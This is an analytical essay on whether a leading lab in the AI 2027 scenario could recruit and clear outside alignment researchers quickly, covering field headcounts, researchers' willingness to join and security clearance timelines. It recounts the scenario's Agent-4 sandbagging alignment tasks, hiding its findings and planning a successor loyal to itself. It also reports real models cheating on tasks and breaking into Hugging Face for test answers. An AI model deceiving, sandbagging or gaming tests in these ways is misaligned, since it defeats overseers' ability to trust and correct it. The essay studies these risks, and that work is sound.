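# Could a leading AI lab absorb outside alignment researchers fast enough in a crisis? The assumption in AI 2027

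## What does AI 2027 say about bringing in outside alignment researchers?

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story, published on 3 April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. It describes, month by month from mid-2025, how AI might overtake people at every kind of mental work and how companies and governments might respond. In one of its two endings, the leading AI company discovers that its best model is working against it and brings in outside experts, several dozen within weeks and hundreds more about two months later, who help to put things right. *AI 2027* says little about whether a real company could take in so many people so quickly, or whether they would be useful once they arrived, although the good outcome depends on both.

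Three people worked on the scenario full time, Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen had done AI safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them engaging. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

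AI 2027 centres on OpenBrain, an invented company that stands for whichever laboratory is in the lead. OpenBrain's strategy is to have AIs do AI research, so that each model speeds up work on the next. AI 2027 expresses this speed-up as a multiplier. A multiplier of 10 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one month as it would in ten months without AI. The multiplier does not include gains from buying more chips.

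Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, including when nobody can check its work. An alignment researcher is someone whose main work is alignment, but AI 2027 counts only people who work on aligning AI smarter than humans.

By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human, and 300,000 copies of it run at about 50 times human speed. It is also misaligned. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks far more than honesty, and it plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain's written rules. An older model, Agent-3, finds that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when noise disturbs its workings, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of Agent-4's internals also detect thoughts of deception and takeover during tasks that give no reason for them. After a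 whistleblower leaks a memo by OpenBrain's alignment researchers to the *New York Times*, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and by 2030 AIs have killed almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and the outside researchers arrive. AI 2027 calls the second ending technically optimistic and does not recommend it as a plan. Lifland told AXRP that the group also worked for a while on a good ending in which a slowdown of two or three months was too short to solve alignment, but that nothing they wrote seemed realistic. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind, so an outside researcher who needed six months to become useful would be too late to help.

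### Clearances and dismissals, May 2027

OpenBrain starts the crisis year with very few alignment researchers near its best models. In January 2027 it restricts knowledge of its newest system to a silo, the small group allowed to know about and work on its most advanced models. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) list the silo's members in the footnotes to the PDF edition: 50 government officials and 200 people from OpenBrain. Of those 200, 140 make the models more capable, 25 work in security, monitoring and control, 15 test for dangerous abilities, ten are executives, and ten work on alignment.

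The group shrinks in May, when OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense starts to require that anyone working on the company's models get a security clearance within two months. The government expedites the process and most employees get through in time, but the company sidelines or fires some non-Americans, people with suspect political views, and "AI safety sympathizers", who it fears might become whistleblowers. AI 2027 judges the loss only somewhat harmful, because AIs already do so much of the work. It estimates that a month later, removing every human researcher would slow OpenBrain's research by half. The best people still help to choose what to study, but when they propose an idea, the AIs often reply that they tested it three weeks ago and found it unpromising.

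That judgement concerns the pace of research in general. The purge could do much more harm to alignment work, since the people OpenBrain pushes out in May are similar to those it tries to recruit in October. Former employees would have been the quickest to bring in because they already knew the company's systems. The purge was also meant to prevent leaks, but somebody leaks the memo anyway.

### Several dozen people, October 2027

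In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain "quickly vets several dozen top external alignment researchers" after the vote and brings them into the project. This first intake immediately reduces groupthink while "quintupling total expertise."

A footnote, printed beneath the passage in the PDF edition, gives the baseline for "quintupling". Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that about ten researchers in the silo have at least a year's experience working out how to align superhuman AI. Quintupling that number means a first intake of about forty, which fits "several dozen". According to the footnote, the count leaves out a few other experienced researchers at OpenBrain who work outside the silo. It also leaves out many people inside the silo who have spent years training less capable systems and attacking them to find their faults, but have only recently begun to think about superhuman ones.

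The result depends heavily on that starting number, which AI 2027 chose for its story. It estimates that real frontier companies had between zero and a few dozen such researchers in early 2025. At a company that began with forty, the same forty newcomers would only double the team. The calculation also counts every newcomer as equal to an existing researcher from the first day.

The newcomers first re-examine Agent-4's studies in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand what a neural network is doing by examining its internal workings. They take frozen copies of the model from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolate them from each other, and ask each the same questions. All the copies claim that the techniques are too complicated for humans. The researchers know the field well enough to doubt this, and when they press for details, the copies can't coordinate their answers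 and contradict one another. Using an AI lie detector that the alignment team has trained on Agent-4's earlier lies, the team discovers that Agent-4 has mostly solved interpretability and has been hiding its discoveries so that it can use them on its successor. OpenBrain's leaders accept this as enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

The enlarged team can also pursue dozens of research agendas in parallel and debate their merits. Most of the resources go to faithful chain of thought, in which the model must reason in plain English and is not trained to make that reasoning look good. The resulting model, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but people can supervise it by reading its reasoning. It is weaker than Agent-4, the model it replaces, with a multiplier of 20 rather than 70.

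In October alone, OpenBrain finds the researchers, vets them, sets them to work, exposes Agent-4 and trains a new model, Safer-1. According to a footnote, the team even enlists Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, because AI research now moves too fast for people working without AI help.

### Hundreds more by January 2028

In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to close the advanced AI projects of the five leading American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The rivals' leaders and much of their staff join the company. By December OpenBrain works under security meant to keep out a hostile state's spies and hackers.

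AI 2027 covers the second intake in one sentence. By January 2028, "hundreds" of alignment researchers have joined "over the last month" and have used Safer-1 as a testbed to develop Safer-2. AI 2027 doesn't say where these people came from. Some could have come over in the November merger, which would make part of the intake a transfer between labs rather than recruitment from outside the industry.

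Safer-2 is the turning point of the ending because it is the first model that is both transparent and aligned. The researchers develop it by repeatedly training a model, reading its chain of thought, comparing that with the goals they meant to instil, and changing the training method. According to a footnote, they train many misaligned models along the way and learn from each, and the newcomers bring many different schools of thought into the company as well as extra labor. Safer-2 performs about as well as Agent-4 did in October, so by then OpenBrain has regained the capability it lost.

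In *AI 2027*, the AIs do most of the intellectual labour and all of the coding for this work, and it estimates that hundreds of top researchers would need many years to do the same work without them. The humans, who stay involved because they do not fully trust the AIs, read reports of experiments, argue, and judge safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

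The outside researchers do not stay useful for long. When Safer-4 arrives in April 2028, almost half a million AI researchers are working at 40 times human speed, and the alignment team cannot keep up. AIs have written most of Safer-4's safety case and tests. Some of the staff beg for more time, but OpenBrain goes ahead anyway.

| Month in the scenario | What happens to the staff | OpenBrain's models and their multipliers |
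|---|---|---|
| May–June 2027 | Clearance rule; dismissals | Agent-3: 10 |
| September 2027 | About ten alignment researchers in the silo | Agent-4: 50 |
| October 2027 | First intake, several dozen | Agent-4: 70; Safer-1: 20 |
| January 2028 | Second intake, hundreds over the past month | Safer-2: about level with Agent-4 in October |
| February 2028 | No change reported | Safer-3: 200 |
| April 2028 | Researchers can no longer keep up | Safer-4: no figure |

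The multipliers make delay matter more. At Safer-1's pace, algorithms advance as much in one month as they ordinarily would in twenty. A researcher who spends the first four weeks learning how OpenBrain works would fall behind by more than a year and a half of ordinary progress.

### What has to hold

Outsiders can rescue a laboratory as they do in this ending only if six things are true. Enough alignment researchers must exist outside the company, about forty for the first intake and several hundred for the second. They must agree to join a company that recently fired people for sharing their worries. The company and the government must admit them, which under the May contract requires a security clearance. Their ramp-up time, the delay between joining a project and contributing at full strength, must last only weeks. The team must still function when it grows from ten people to fifty, and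 then to hundreds. And the newcomers must contribute something that the AIs can't be trusted to contribute.

AI 2027 gives a reason to think outside researchers would help. A footnote to the race ending says the ten researchers mainly need more human judgement, because Agent-3 cannot reliably tell good solutions from ones that merely look good. AI 2027 says only that outsiders are admitted "quickly", and it doesn't discuss whether they would be willing to join or how long they would take to get up to speed.

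A company choosing forty "top" outsiders in a hurry needs some of the judgement it is trying to bring in. In another footnote, AI 2027 describes alignment as a young field with no settled methods and no established hierarchy, where one can find an expert to endorse almost any approach, and experts are especially likely to endorse their own. In the story, this hurts DeepCent, which has even less expertise than OpenBrain had in August and picks a strategy that seems sound to everyone in the room.

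An argument that depends on six conditions can be weak even if each condition is fairly likely to hold. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, all six would hold about one time in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). This figure is only an illustration, because the real conditions are not independent and several could hold in part. If twenty of the forty turned the company down, for example, OpenBrain would have thirty experienced researchers instead of fifty, which is still three times what it started with. The need for human judgement leaves less room for failure, because adding people would help very little if the newcomers were no better than Agent-3 at telling a sound solution from a fake.

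The first intake is only forty people, so it depends mostly on how fast they can get in and start work. The second is several hundred, who are harder to find and manage, though by December the company has had two months to prepare.

### How near the authors think such a moment is

When they published AI 2027, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to match people in all areas, though their median estimates were somewhat later. For a while, progress seemed slower than the scenario predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put it at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported timelines only slightly shorter than before.

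On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development substantially. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on AIs with no human researchers than employ the world's best human team without AIs. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast of the group, and he gave only even odds that this would happen before 2029. Their main new evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. If METR is right, that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The group's simple extrapolations put the milestone between July 2027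 and mid-2028, and its more elaborate model, fitted to METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027.

The same post warns that companies are not on track to align such a system and calls for an industry-wide pause. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches this milestone in August 2027, two months before it seeks outside help. A real laboratory that reached it in 2027 would have to recruit from the people who work on alignment today and whoever joins them in the next few months.

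## How many alignment researchers are there, and would they come?

About 620 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety in September 2025, according to the most detailed public count. Someone working half time counts as half an FTE. Technical AI safety is a wider field than alignment, since it also covers research on stopping people from misusing chatbots and on testing models for dangerous abilities. Policy, advocacy and other non-technical work made up roughly another 500 FTEs in the same count.

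Finding forty recruits in a field of that size looks easy, but finding several hundred looks hard. Both judgments depend on who counts as an alignment researcher and how many would accept an offer.

### The 2025 count and its errors

The count lists 68 active technical organisations that work on AI safety. Its author found them partly with Google's AI research tool, Gemini Deep Research, and estimated each one's full-time safety staff from its staff page, LinkedIn and its publications. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is the largest, with 50 full-time equivalents. Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. More than half of the organisations have five or fewer.

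The author also fitted a curve to the totals for 2010 to 2025 and found the technical workforce had grown 21 percent a year. At that rate it would reach about 790 FTEs at the end of 2026 and 950 at the end of 2027. The first intake of forty would then take about 4 percent of the field. AI 2027 doesn't say how many "hundreds" join in the second intake, but 300 people would be about a third of the field worldwide, and 500 would be more than half.

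Readers of the count soon found errors. It lists the non-profit Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40, and the author has agreed this was a mistake. Most of the other errors make the total too low. The list gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 FTEs, while someone who works there estimated 18. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had passed 40. The list leaves out academics who work on safety without using the label, and includes only one group at a Chinese university. The missing Chinese researchers matter less here, because a secret American project in a race with China is unlikely to admit them.

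Earlier versions were too low as well. The author's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about a fifth below the new count, and the new data also raise the figures for past years. One reader inferred from these revisions that the true number today might be 50 to 100 percent higher than the count. The field would then have 1,400 to 1,900 FTEs at the end of 2027, and 300 recruits would be between a sixth and a fifth of it.

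The growth rate is probably too low because the method gives each organisation its present size from the year it was founded. It counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, for example. Overstating the past makes growth look slower. The author's estimate for 2022 was 300 technical FTEs, which implies that the field doubled in three years, or grew by 26 percent a year. At that rate it would reach about 1,040 at the end of 2027 instead of 950, which is a small difference.

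### What the 2026 figures add

Newer figures cover only parts of the field, but they show how much the count depends on what is labelled "safety". In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that everyone who works on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. The figure for the same four companies in the September 2025 list is 85.

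Hiring in the six months between the two counts can't explain most of that gap. OpenAI has about 200 safety staff on one count and 15 on the other. As Mentat points out, the column leaves "safety" undefined, and the word could cover alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), policy and moderating what users do. OpenBrain could use some of these people, particularly the red-teamers, but content moderators aren't alignment researchers.

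Looser definitions give much larger numbers. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* cites an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, counting researchers at large companies and universities. Conference papers also suggest a larger field. One project had a language model classify every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.3 percent of the total in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, when ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999 of them. The project could check 954 of those for links to known safety organisations and funders, and found them in only 150.

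Most published safety research therefore comes from people whom a list of safety organisations would miss. They widen the pool for a company that needs several hundred capable people. But many of them have written one or two safety papers among other work, and few would count as primarily alignment researchers.

### Counting only those who work on superhuman AI

AI 2027 uses a much stricter definition for its baseline of ten researchers, who have all worked on superhuman AI for at least a year.

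Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives a reason to take the distinction seriously. He told Tom Reed, a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, in June 2026 that he expects a "phase shift" when models become better than the people supervising them, and that all present evidence comes from models before that shift. As an example, he said his team at DeepMind had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When they then trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. A researcher whose methods work on today's models can't assume they will work on a very different one.

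Nobody has published a count on the strict definition, but the conference papers give a rough idea of how the field divides. Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted since 2019, 657 are on interpretability and 457 on alignment training. Another 783 are on adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards, which mostly concern attacks and misuse. Only 239, about 10 percent, are on the topics closest to superhuman AI:

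- scalable oversight, or how people can supervise work that they can't check themselves (164 papers);
- scheming and deception by models (34);
- agent foundations, the theory of systems that pursue goals (27);
- control, which means limiting the harm that a possibly hostile model can do (9);
- model organisms, which are models that researchers make misaligned on purpose in order to study them (5).

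Requiring a year's experience by the end of 2027 also excludes anyone who wasn't in the field at the end of 2026, which leaves at most about 790 people. The illustration below applies the shares from the conference papers to that number.

| Who counts | People at the end of 2027 | Share taken by 40 recruits | Share taken by 300 recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in technical AI safety | 950 | 4% | 32% |
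| Those with at least a year's experience | 790 | 5% | 38% |
| Of these, people in interpretability, alignment training or the five topics above | 460 | 9% | 65% |
| Of these, people in the five topics only | 80 | 50% | Nearly four times the pool |

The bottom row is probably too low because researchers publish much of their work on control and deception as preprints and blog posts. If a quarter of experienced people worked on these topics instead of a tenth, the pool would be about 200. Some of them would already work at OpenBrain, which reduces the number it can recruit.

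On the strict definition, the first intake is possible, but OpenBrain would need between a fifth and a half of all the qualified people in the world, and the second intake isn't possible. Most of the hundreds of people in the second intake would be specialists in interpretability, training or robustness who are new to the problem of superhuman AI. They could still be useful, since many of them already do work close to reading a model's chain of thought and comparing training methods. But they would add much less of the expertise OpenBrain lacks than you would expect from hundreds of researchers.

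### The shortage of senior people

Many people want to enter the field. An April 2026 review of hiring in the field estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships that year, about three times the number of full-time technical jobs. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. MATS, one of the best known, reports that 80 percent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety, though the review notes that the share may be lower for other programmes. Technical jobs are growing by 21 percent a year, which adds only about 130 to 170, so most of the 2026 fellows will either not get one or go to places that the count misses.

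The organisations that might employ these researchers lack people to supervise them. Hiring managers told a MATS staff member in interviews that they are very selective because experienced researchers are scarce, and that they look for recruits who can contribute without much guidance. Research managers are especially hard to find, even though a good one need not be an outstanding researcher. According to the review, recent progress in AI is also shifting demand from junior to senior people. Senior operations staff, who would have to organise an intake of hundreds, are scarce too.

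OpenBrain would have the same problem more severely. It could fill the second intake with recent fellows in a few weeks, but 300 of them would mean six newcomers for each of the fifty people on the enlarged team. And if the first intake took forty of the field's most experienced people, the fellowships would lose many of their mentors two months before the second intake.

METR, the evaluator whose estimate of Anthropic's progress changed the AI 2027 authors' forecasts, shows that experienced people are hard to hire even with money. Its founder, Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR could raise the funds it needed but was limited by talent. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports that METR had 35 staff and was offering up to $503,000 a year. Barnes wanted a team many times larger. METR had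 31 FTEs in the September 2025 list, so it had grown by only a few people in almost a year.

METR's trouble hiring is better evidence about how many suitable people there are than about whether they would come in a crisis. METR is looking for permanent staff who meet a high standard, and it competes with AI companies that pay similar salaries and also offer shares. OpenBrain would be offering a few months' work on the most important problem in the field, with access to a model that no outsider has seen.

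Accounts also differ on where METR's staff came from. Someone who follows its hiring closely said that only two or three of them had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. A critic replied that about half the staff had been around the field for four to eight years. If the first account is right, a strong safety organisation can recruit largely from outside the field, provided it has time to train people.

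### What would release them

The September 2025 list divides by employer into roughly 90 FTEs at frontier AI companies, 50 at government bodies, 130 at universities, and 340 at non-profits and small companies.

The company researchers have the most experience with very large models, but they would be hard to recruit in October 2027, when in the scenario they still work for OpenBrain's competitors. Their shares help to keep them there. According to 金融界, Chris Painter, METR's president, said that more company staff might join METR if regulation gave it a clearer role, and that METR pays about as much as the companies but offers no equity. The government's November merger removes the obstacle, because the rivals' alignment teams no longer have their own models to align.

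Rival labs are therefore the best source for the second intake, though a poor one for the first. If OpenBrain were OpenAI, the other three companies in Olson's count would supply about 170 safety staff, more than half of an intake of 300. If OpenBrain were one of the others, OpenAI alone would supply about 200. Many of these would be policy or moderation staff, so the number of alignment researchers would be lower. The transfer would take almost nothing away from the rest of the field.

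Nearly all of the government researchers on the list work for the UK AI Security Institute, so the British government would have to agree to lend them. In AI 2027, America's allies are furious in October 2027 when they learn that the US has been placating them with brief looks at obsolete models, and European leaders demand a pause. Britain might be glad to send people, since that would be its best way to find out what was happening, but the White House might refuse them for the same reason. Irving told Reed that the institute's closeness to national security was one of its main advantages over a company. That closeness might also make it easier for its staff to get security clearances.

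Non-profits are the largest group, and their staff are the easiest to release. Their donors fund them to reduce the risk that OpenBrain is facing, so a director could send half the staff to California for three months without going against the donors' wishes. METR describes its purpose as finding and publishing evidence "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes." Some of the 340 would not be useful because they run fellowships and events instead of doing research. The small companies in this group, such as the interpretability firm Goodfire with 29 FTEs, have investors who would want something in return for lending staff.

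University researchers have fewer commercial ties, but October falls in the middle of a teaching term. A professor can take leave in an emergency. Doctoral students would find it harder to join, because they need publications and a secret project would give them none. OpenBrain could still find the largest number of extra people in this group, since so many authors of safety papers work outside the organisations on the list.

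The three groups outside the large companies together had about 520 FTEs in 2025, so forty of them for a few months is a modest request. But in October OpenBrain wants the forty best, who are the people their own organisations can least easily spare.

### Would critics of the companies accept?

Some of the best candidates distrust the companies that would invite them. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) describes two events from February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter about constant pressure to set aside what matters most. OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team after 16 months and moved its seven members to other work. The closure is weak evidence about alignment research, because the team had the broader task of ensuring that OpenAI's work benefits humanity. Sharma's letter is more relevant,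 since it came from a senior safety researcher at the company with the strongest reputation for safety.

The criticism continued in September, when Huo (2026) reported in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* that some researchers thought the industry was racing ahead while safety measures lagged. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster, so their number is weak evidence of how many alignment researchers would turn down an invitation.

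A few critics object to helping AI companies at all. They argue that safety-minded researchers have sped up AI development by joining them, and that Anthropic's early staff were in effect moderate accelerationists. Someone who holds this view might refuse to help even in an emergency, reasoning that a safer model would only let OpenBrain resume the race. The scenario gives this view some support, because OpenBrain does resume the race with Safer-3 and Safer-4.

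The invitation would reach most critics at a better moment than any before, because their complaint is that companies won't slow down and OpenBrain has just voted to do so. In July 2026, according to 金融界, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI labs signed an open letter warning that AI may already be developing faster than people can control it. They were still working at the labs when they signed, so concern about a company evidently doesn't stop large numbers of people from working there.

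OpenBrain's conduct, starting with the May dismissals, would deter outside researchers more than the industry's reputation would. In AI 2027, the government also wiretaps OpenBrain's employees to protect its secrets, and the faction that wants to go faster remains strong after the 6–4 vote. A sensible outsider would want to know whether the effort could end if two votes changed, and whether they could say so publicly if it did.

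Recent events suggest that critics accept inside access when the terms are good. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it cheated repeatedly on difficult tasks. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get answers to a test. It then invited METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, to investigate, as 金融界 reports. In November METR published its assessment of AI research inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, complained that Anthropic had redacted part of it, but METR still published a great deal that only insiders had known.

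In all three cases the outsiders stayed with their own employers and could publish at least some of what they found. Accepting a job in a classified silo is a much bigger step. Companies already have arrangements between the two. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists an Anthropic Residency, a paid placement of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders. More critics would probably accept a residency like this than an employment contract, especially if it guaranteed their right to leave and to report concerns to someone outside the company.

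Even if half of those invited said yes, OpenBrain would have to invite 80 people, everyone in the bottom row of the table, to get 40. To get 300, it would have to invite 600, or nearly two thirds of the technical field. The merger of the labs would make the intake of 300 much easier, because OpenBrain would absorb people along with their employers.

### What outside oversight would lose

Irving told Reed that many safety researchers at AI companies should instead leave for governments or non-profits, because a company that already has many of them gains little from one more. He added that it would probably be bad if they all left at once. The same reasoning supports joining OpenBrain in October 2027, when only ten alignment researchers are working inside the silo on the most dangerous model in the world. An extra person there would be worth far more than one on a large safety team today.

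Irving also suspects that the companies have undergone "evaporative cooling", in which people who doubt that good behaviour in today's models will carry over to stronger ones tend to leave. Those who stay would then be more optimistic than the field as a whole. If he is right, outsiders would bring doubts that OpenBrain's remaining staff lack, which supports AI 2027's claim that outsiders would reduce groupthink. But this benefit would fade as they came to share the company's information, deadlines and reasons for going ahead.

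The best recruits are often the people who check the companies from outside. The September 2025 list has only three organisations in its evaluations category, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, which together had 100 FTEs. If OpenBrain took its forty from these three, it would remove 40 percent of the people whose main job is to test companies' models independently. The rival American labs would still be running in October, with fewer outsiders checking them.

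After the merger, OpenBrain would be the only US company left to check, but it would control half of the world's AI computing power and employ the people best able to judge it. Governments would also lose a source of advice. Irving said that when he was at the UK institute, other governments listened more readily to evidence from METR and Apollo if the institute presented it alongside its own research. A British official couldn't easily present such evidence if the researchers were bound to secrecy inside an American project.

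The loss would be greatest in April 2028, when OpenBrain relies on the AIs' own safety case for Safer-4. An independent group that had access to the tests, and had not spent six months building the system, could tell the Oversight Committee that the evidence was too weak. OpenBrain could preserve such a group by borrowing only a few people from each evaluator and recruiting the rest of its forty outside researchers from research non-profits and universities. But it would then miss some of the strongest candidates in a pool that may contain fewer than a hundred people.

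## Could they get security clearances in time?

Most of them could not get a full clearance in time. In mid-2026 a company employee who applied for a Top Secret clearance could expect to wait about eight months, but the first intake starts work within weeks of the October vote. American citizens with clean records could probably get temporary access in a few weeks, and people who already hold a clearance might start within days. Foreign citizens have almost no way to get access if the government treats the project as Top Secret.

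*AI 2027* says only that OpenBrain "quickly vets" the first intake, and doesn't mention clearances for them. But under the May contract, everyone who works on the company's models needs a clearance. Either the government grants clearances much faster than usual in October or it waives its own rule.

### How someone gets a clearance

A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information. Researchers can't apply for one on their own. A government-approved employer with classified work has to sponsor them. OpenBrain could do this because it already has a defence contract.

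US federal regulations (eCFR) let a contractor request an investigation before a candidate starts work if it has made a written offer and the candidate has accepted in writing. The job must then begin within 45 days of the clearance. OpenBrain could therefore start the process the day a researcher accepted in writing, even if that person needed a month to leave another job.

The candidate gives fingerprints and fills in Standard Form 86, a detailed questionnaire about their life. A security officer at the company checks the form for completeness. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most of the government's background investigations, then looks into the candidate's history. In the last stage, adjudication, officials weigh the findings and decide whether to trust the candidate. A successful candidate signs a nondisclosure agreement before seeing anything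 classified.

The level of clearance matters as well. The Congressional Research Service (2013) lists three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Some Top Secret material is in compartments with stricter standards for access. Sensitive Compartmented Information covers intelligence sources and methods, and Special Access Programs cover highly sensitive projects. A Top Secret clearance doesn't by itself give access to these compartments, because the authority in charge of each one decides separately who gets access.

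*AI 2027* doesn't specify which clearance level OpenBrain's staff need. A Defense Department training guide, CDSE's *Receive and Maintain Your National Security Eligibility*, puts jobs in the most sensitive category if they could compromise technologies vital to America's strategic advantage. Jobs in the silo fit that description well, so staff would probably need at least a Top Secret clearance, and likely access to a special compartment too.

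Compartmented access can add a lot of time. At a March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC (2026), a committee where officials and contractors discuss industrial security, an industry member complained that problems with nominating people for this access had gone unresolved for more than a year. Intelligence agencies are even slower, with the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, a guide for job applicants, giving an average of 9 to 12 months for a process that includes a polygraph test at some agencies.

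### What the published times measure

Published figures for how long a Top Secret case takes in 2026 range from 24 to 243 days because they measure different things. A widely quoted figure, 57 days, comes from the second-quarter edition of the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees reform of the government's vetting. It is the average for Top Secret investigations in January to March 2026, and the average for Secret is 44 days. Both figures exclude the slowest tenth of cases and all the time before and after the investigation.

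Even as a measure of investigations, 57 days looks too low. The third-quarter *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 90 days for Top Secret investigations in the same months, also excluding the slowest tenth of cases. The 57-day figure described speeds "by the end of the quarter", so it probably reflects the last few weeks and the 90-day figure the whole quarter. For April to June, the average was 67 days excluding the slowest tenth and 82 days when the council counted every case.

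OpenBrain's recruits would be contractors, so figures for industry are the best guide. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, reports that DCSA took an average of 243 days to process an initial Top Secret clearance in the same quarter: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. A Secret clearance took 197 days, including 117 for adjudication.

The council's government-wide average is much lower, about 148 days for January to March, but it omits the slowest tenth of cases and mixes contractors with other applicants. William Henderson, a retired clearance investigator, explained on ClearanceJobs that the many military recruits in the government-wide data make its averages very different from those for contractors.

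None of these figures is precise. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, checked 42 official timeliness statistics from 2024 and found 36 inaccurate (Jones, *DCSA Processing Times*). Agencies say they have since fixed the calculation. As the table shows, an error of a few weeks would not change the result for OpenBrain.

| Route | Published time | Date of access if the case starts on 15 October 2027 | OpenBrain's position by then |
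|---|---|---|---|
| Early permission to start work, Top Secret tier | 24 days | 8 November 2027 | Safer-1 in use |
| The council's target for a full Top Secret clearance | 75 days | 29 December 2027 | Safer-2 nearly ready |
| Top Secret, whole government, fastest 90% | 148 days | 11 March 2028 | Safer-3 in use |
| Secret, industry, all cases | 197 days | 29 April 2028 | Safer-4 in use |
| Top Secret, industry, all cases | 243 days | 14 June 2028 | Safer-4 two months old |
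| Intelligence agencies | 9–12 months | July–October 2028 | Long after Safer-4 |

A researcher who applied through the ordinary industry process in October would be cleared two months after the alignment team lost the ability to follow the AIs' work. Members of the second intake would need Top Secret clearance by mid-January 2028. At the industry average, they would have to apply in mid-May 2027, five months before the vote.

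### How far the government could speed this up

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's existing staff get most of their clearances within two months in the summer of 2027, about four times as fast as the 2026 industry average. That speed might be possible for a small group with White House support, because cases probably spend much of the wait in a queue. DCSA had about 121,000 investigations pending at the end of June 2026, and forty more would not noticeably increase its workload.

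Officials already have ways of singling out urgent cases. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, DCSA's *NISP Notification* (2025) required agencies to confirm by name which contractors needed new clearances for work allowed to continue. The same restriction could affect the first intake if the crisis came in October, because the federal fiscal year begins on the 1st and another shutdown could start then. A project central to national security would presumably qualify for an exception, but an agency would still have to confirm the names.

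AI might shorten investigations too. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June 2026 that DCSA was trying to have AI make many small decisions and pass the results to a person. By October 2027 in the scenario, AI would be far better. But investigation takes only 97 of the 243 days in an industry Top Secret case. Even if AI eliminated that stage, an October applicant would still wait until March unless adjudication also sped up.

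The government already automates adjudication in simpler cases. By mid-2026, 39 of the 68 agencies the council wants using the service had adopted it. Top Secret cases for people with many foreign contacts are harder to automate, and officials might not want to leave them to AI soon after the country's best model came under suspicion of deceiving its makers.

### Temporary access before the investigation ends

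The best route for most of the first intake is temporary eligibility, also called an interim clearance. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the policy in *Temporary Eligibility* (2020), also known as Security Executive Agent Directive 8. The directive draws on Executive Order 12968, which governs access to classified information. It covers temporary access at any level, temporary access to a higher level than a person already holds, and one-time access, when officials decide this is in the interest of national security.

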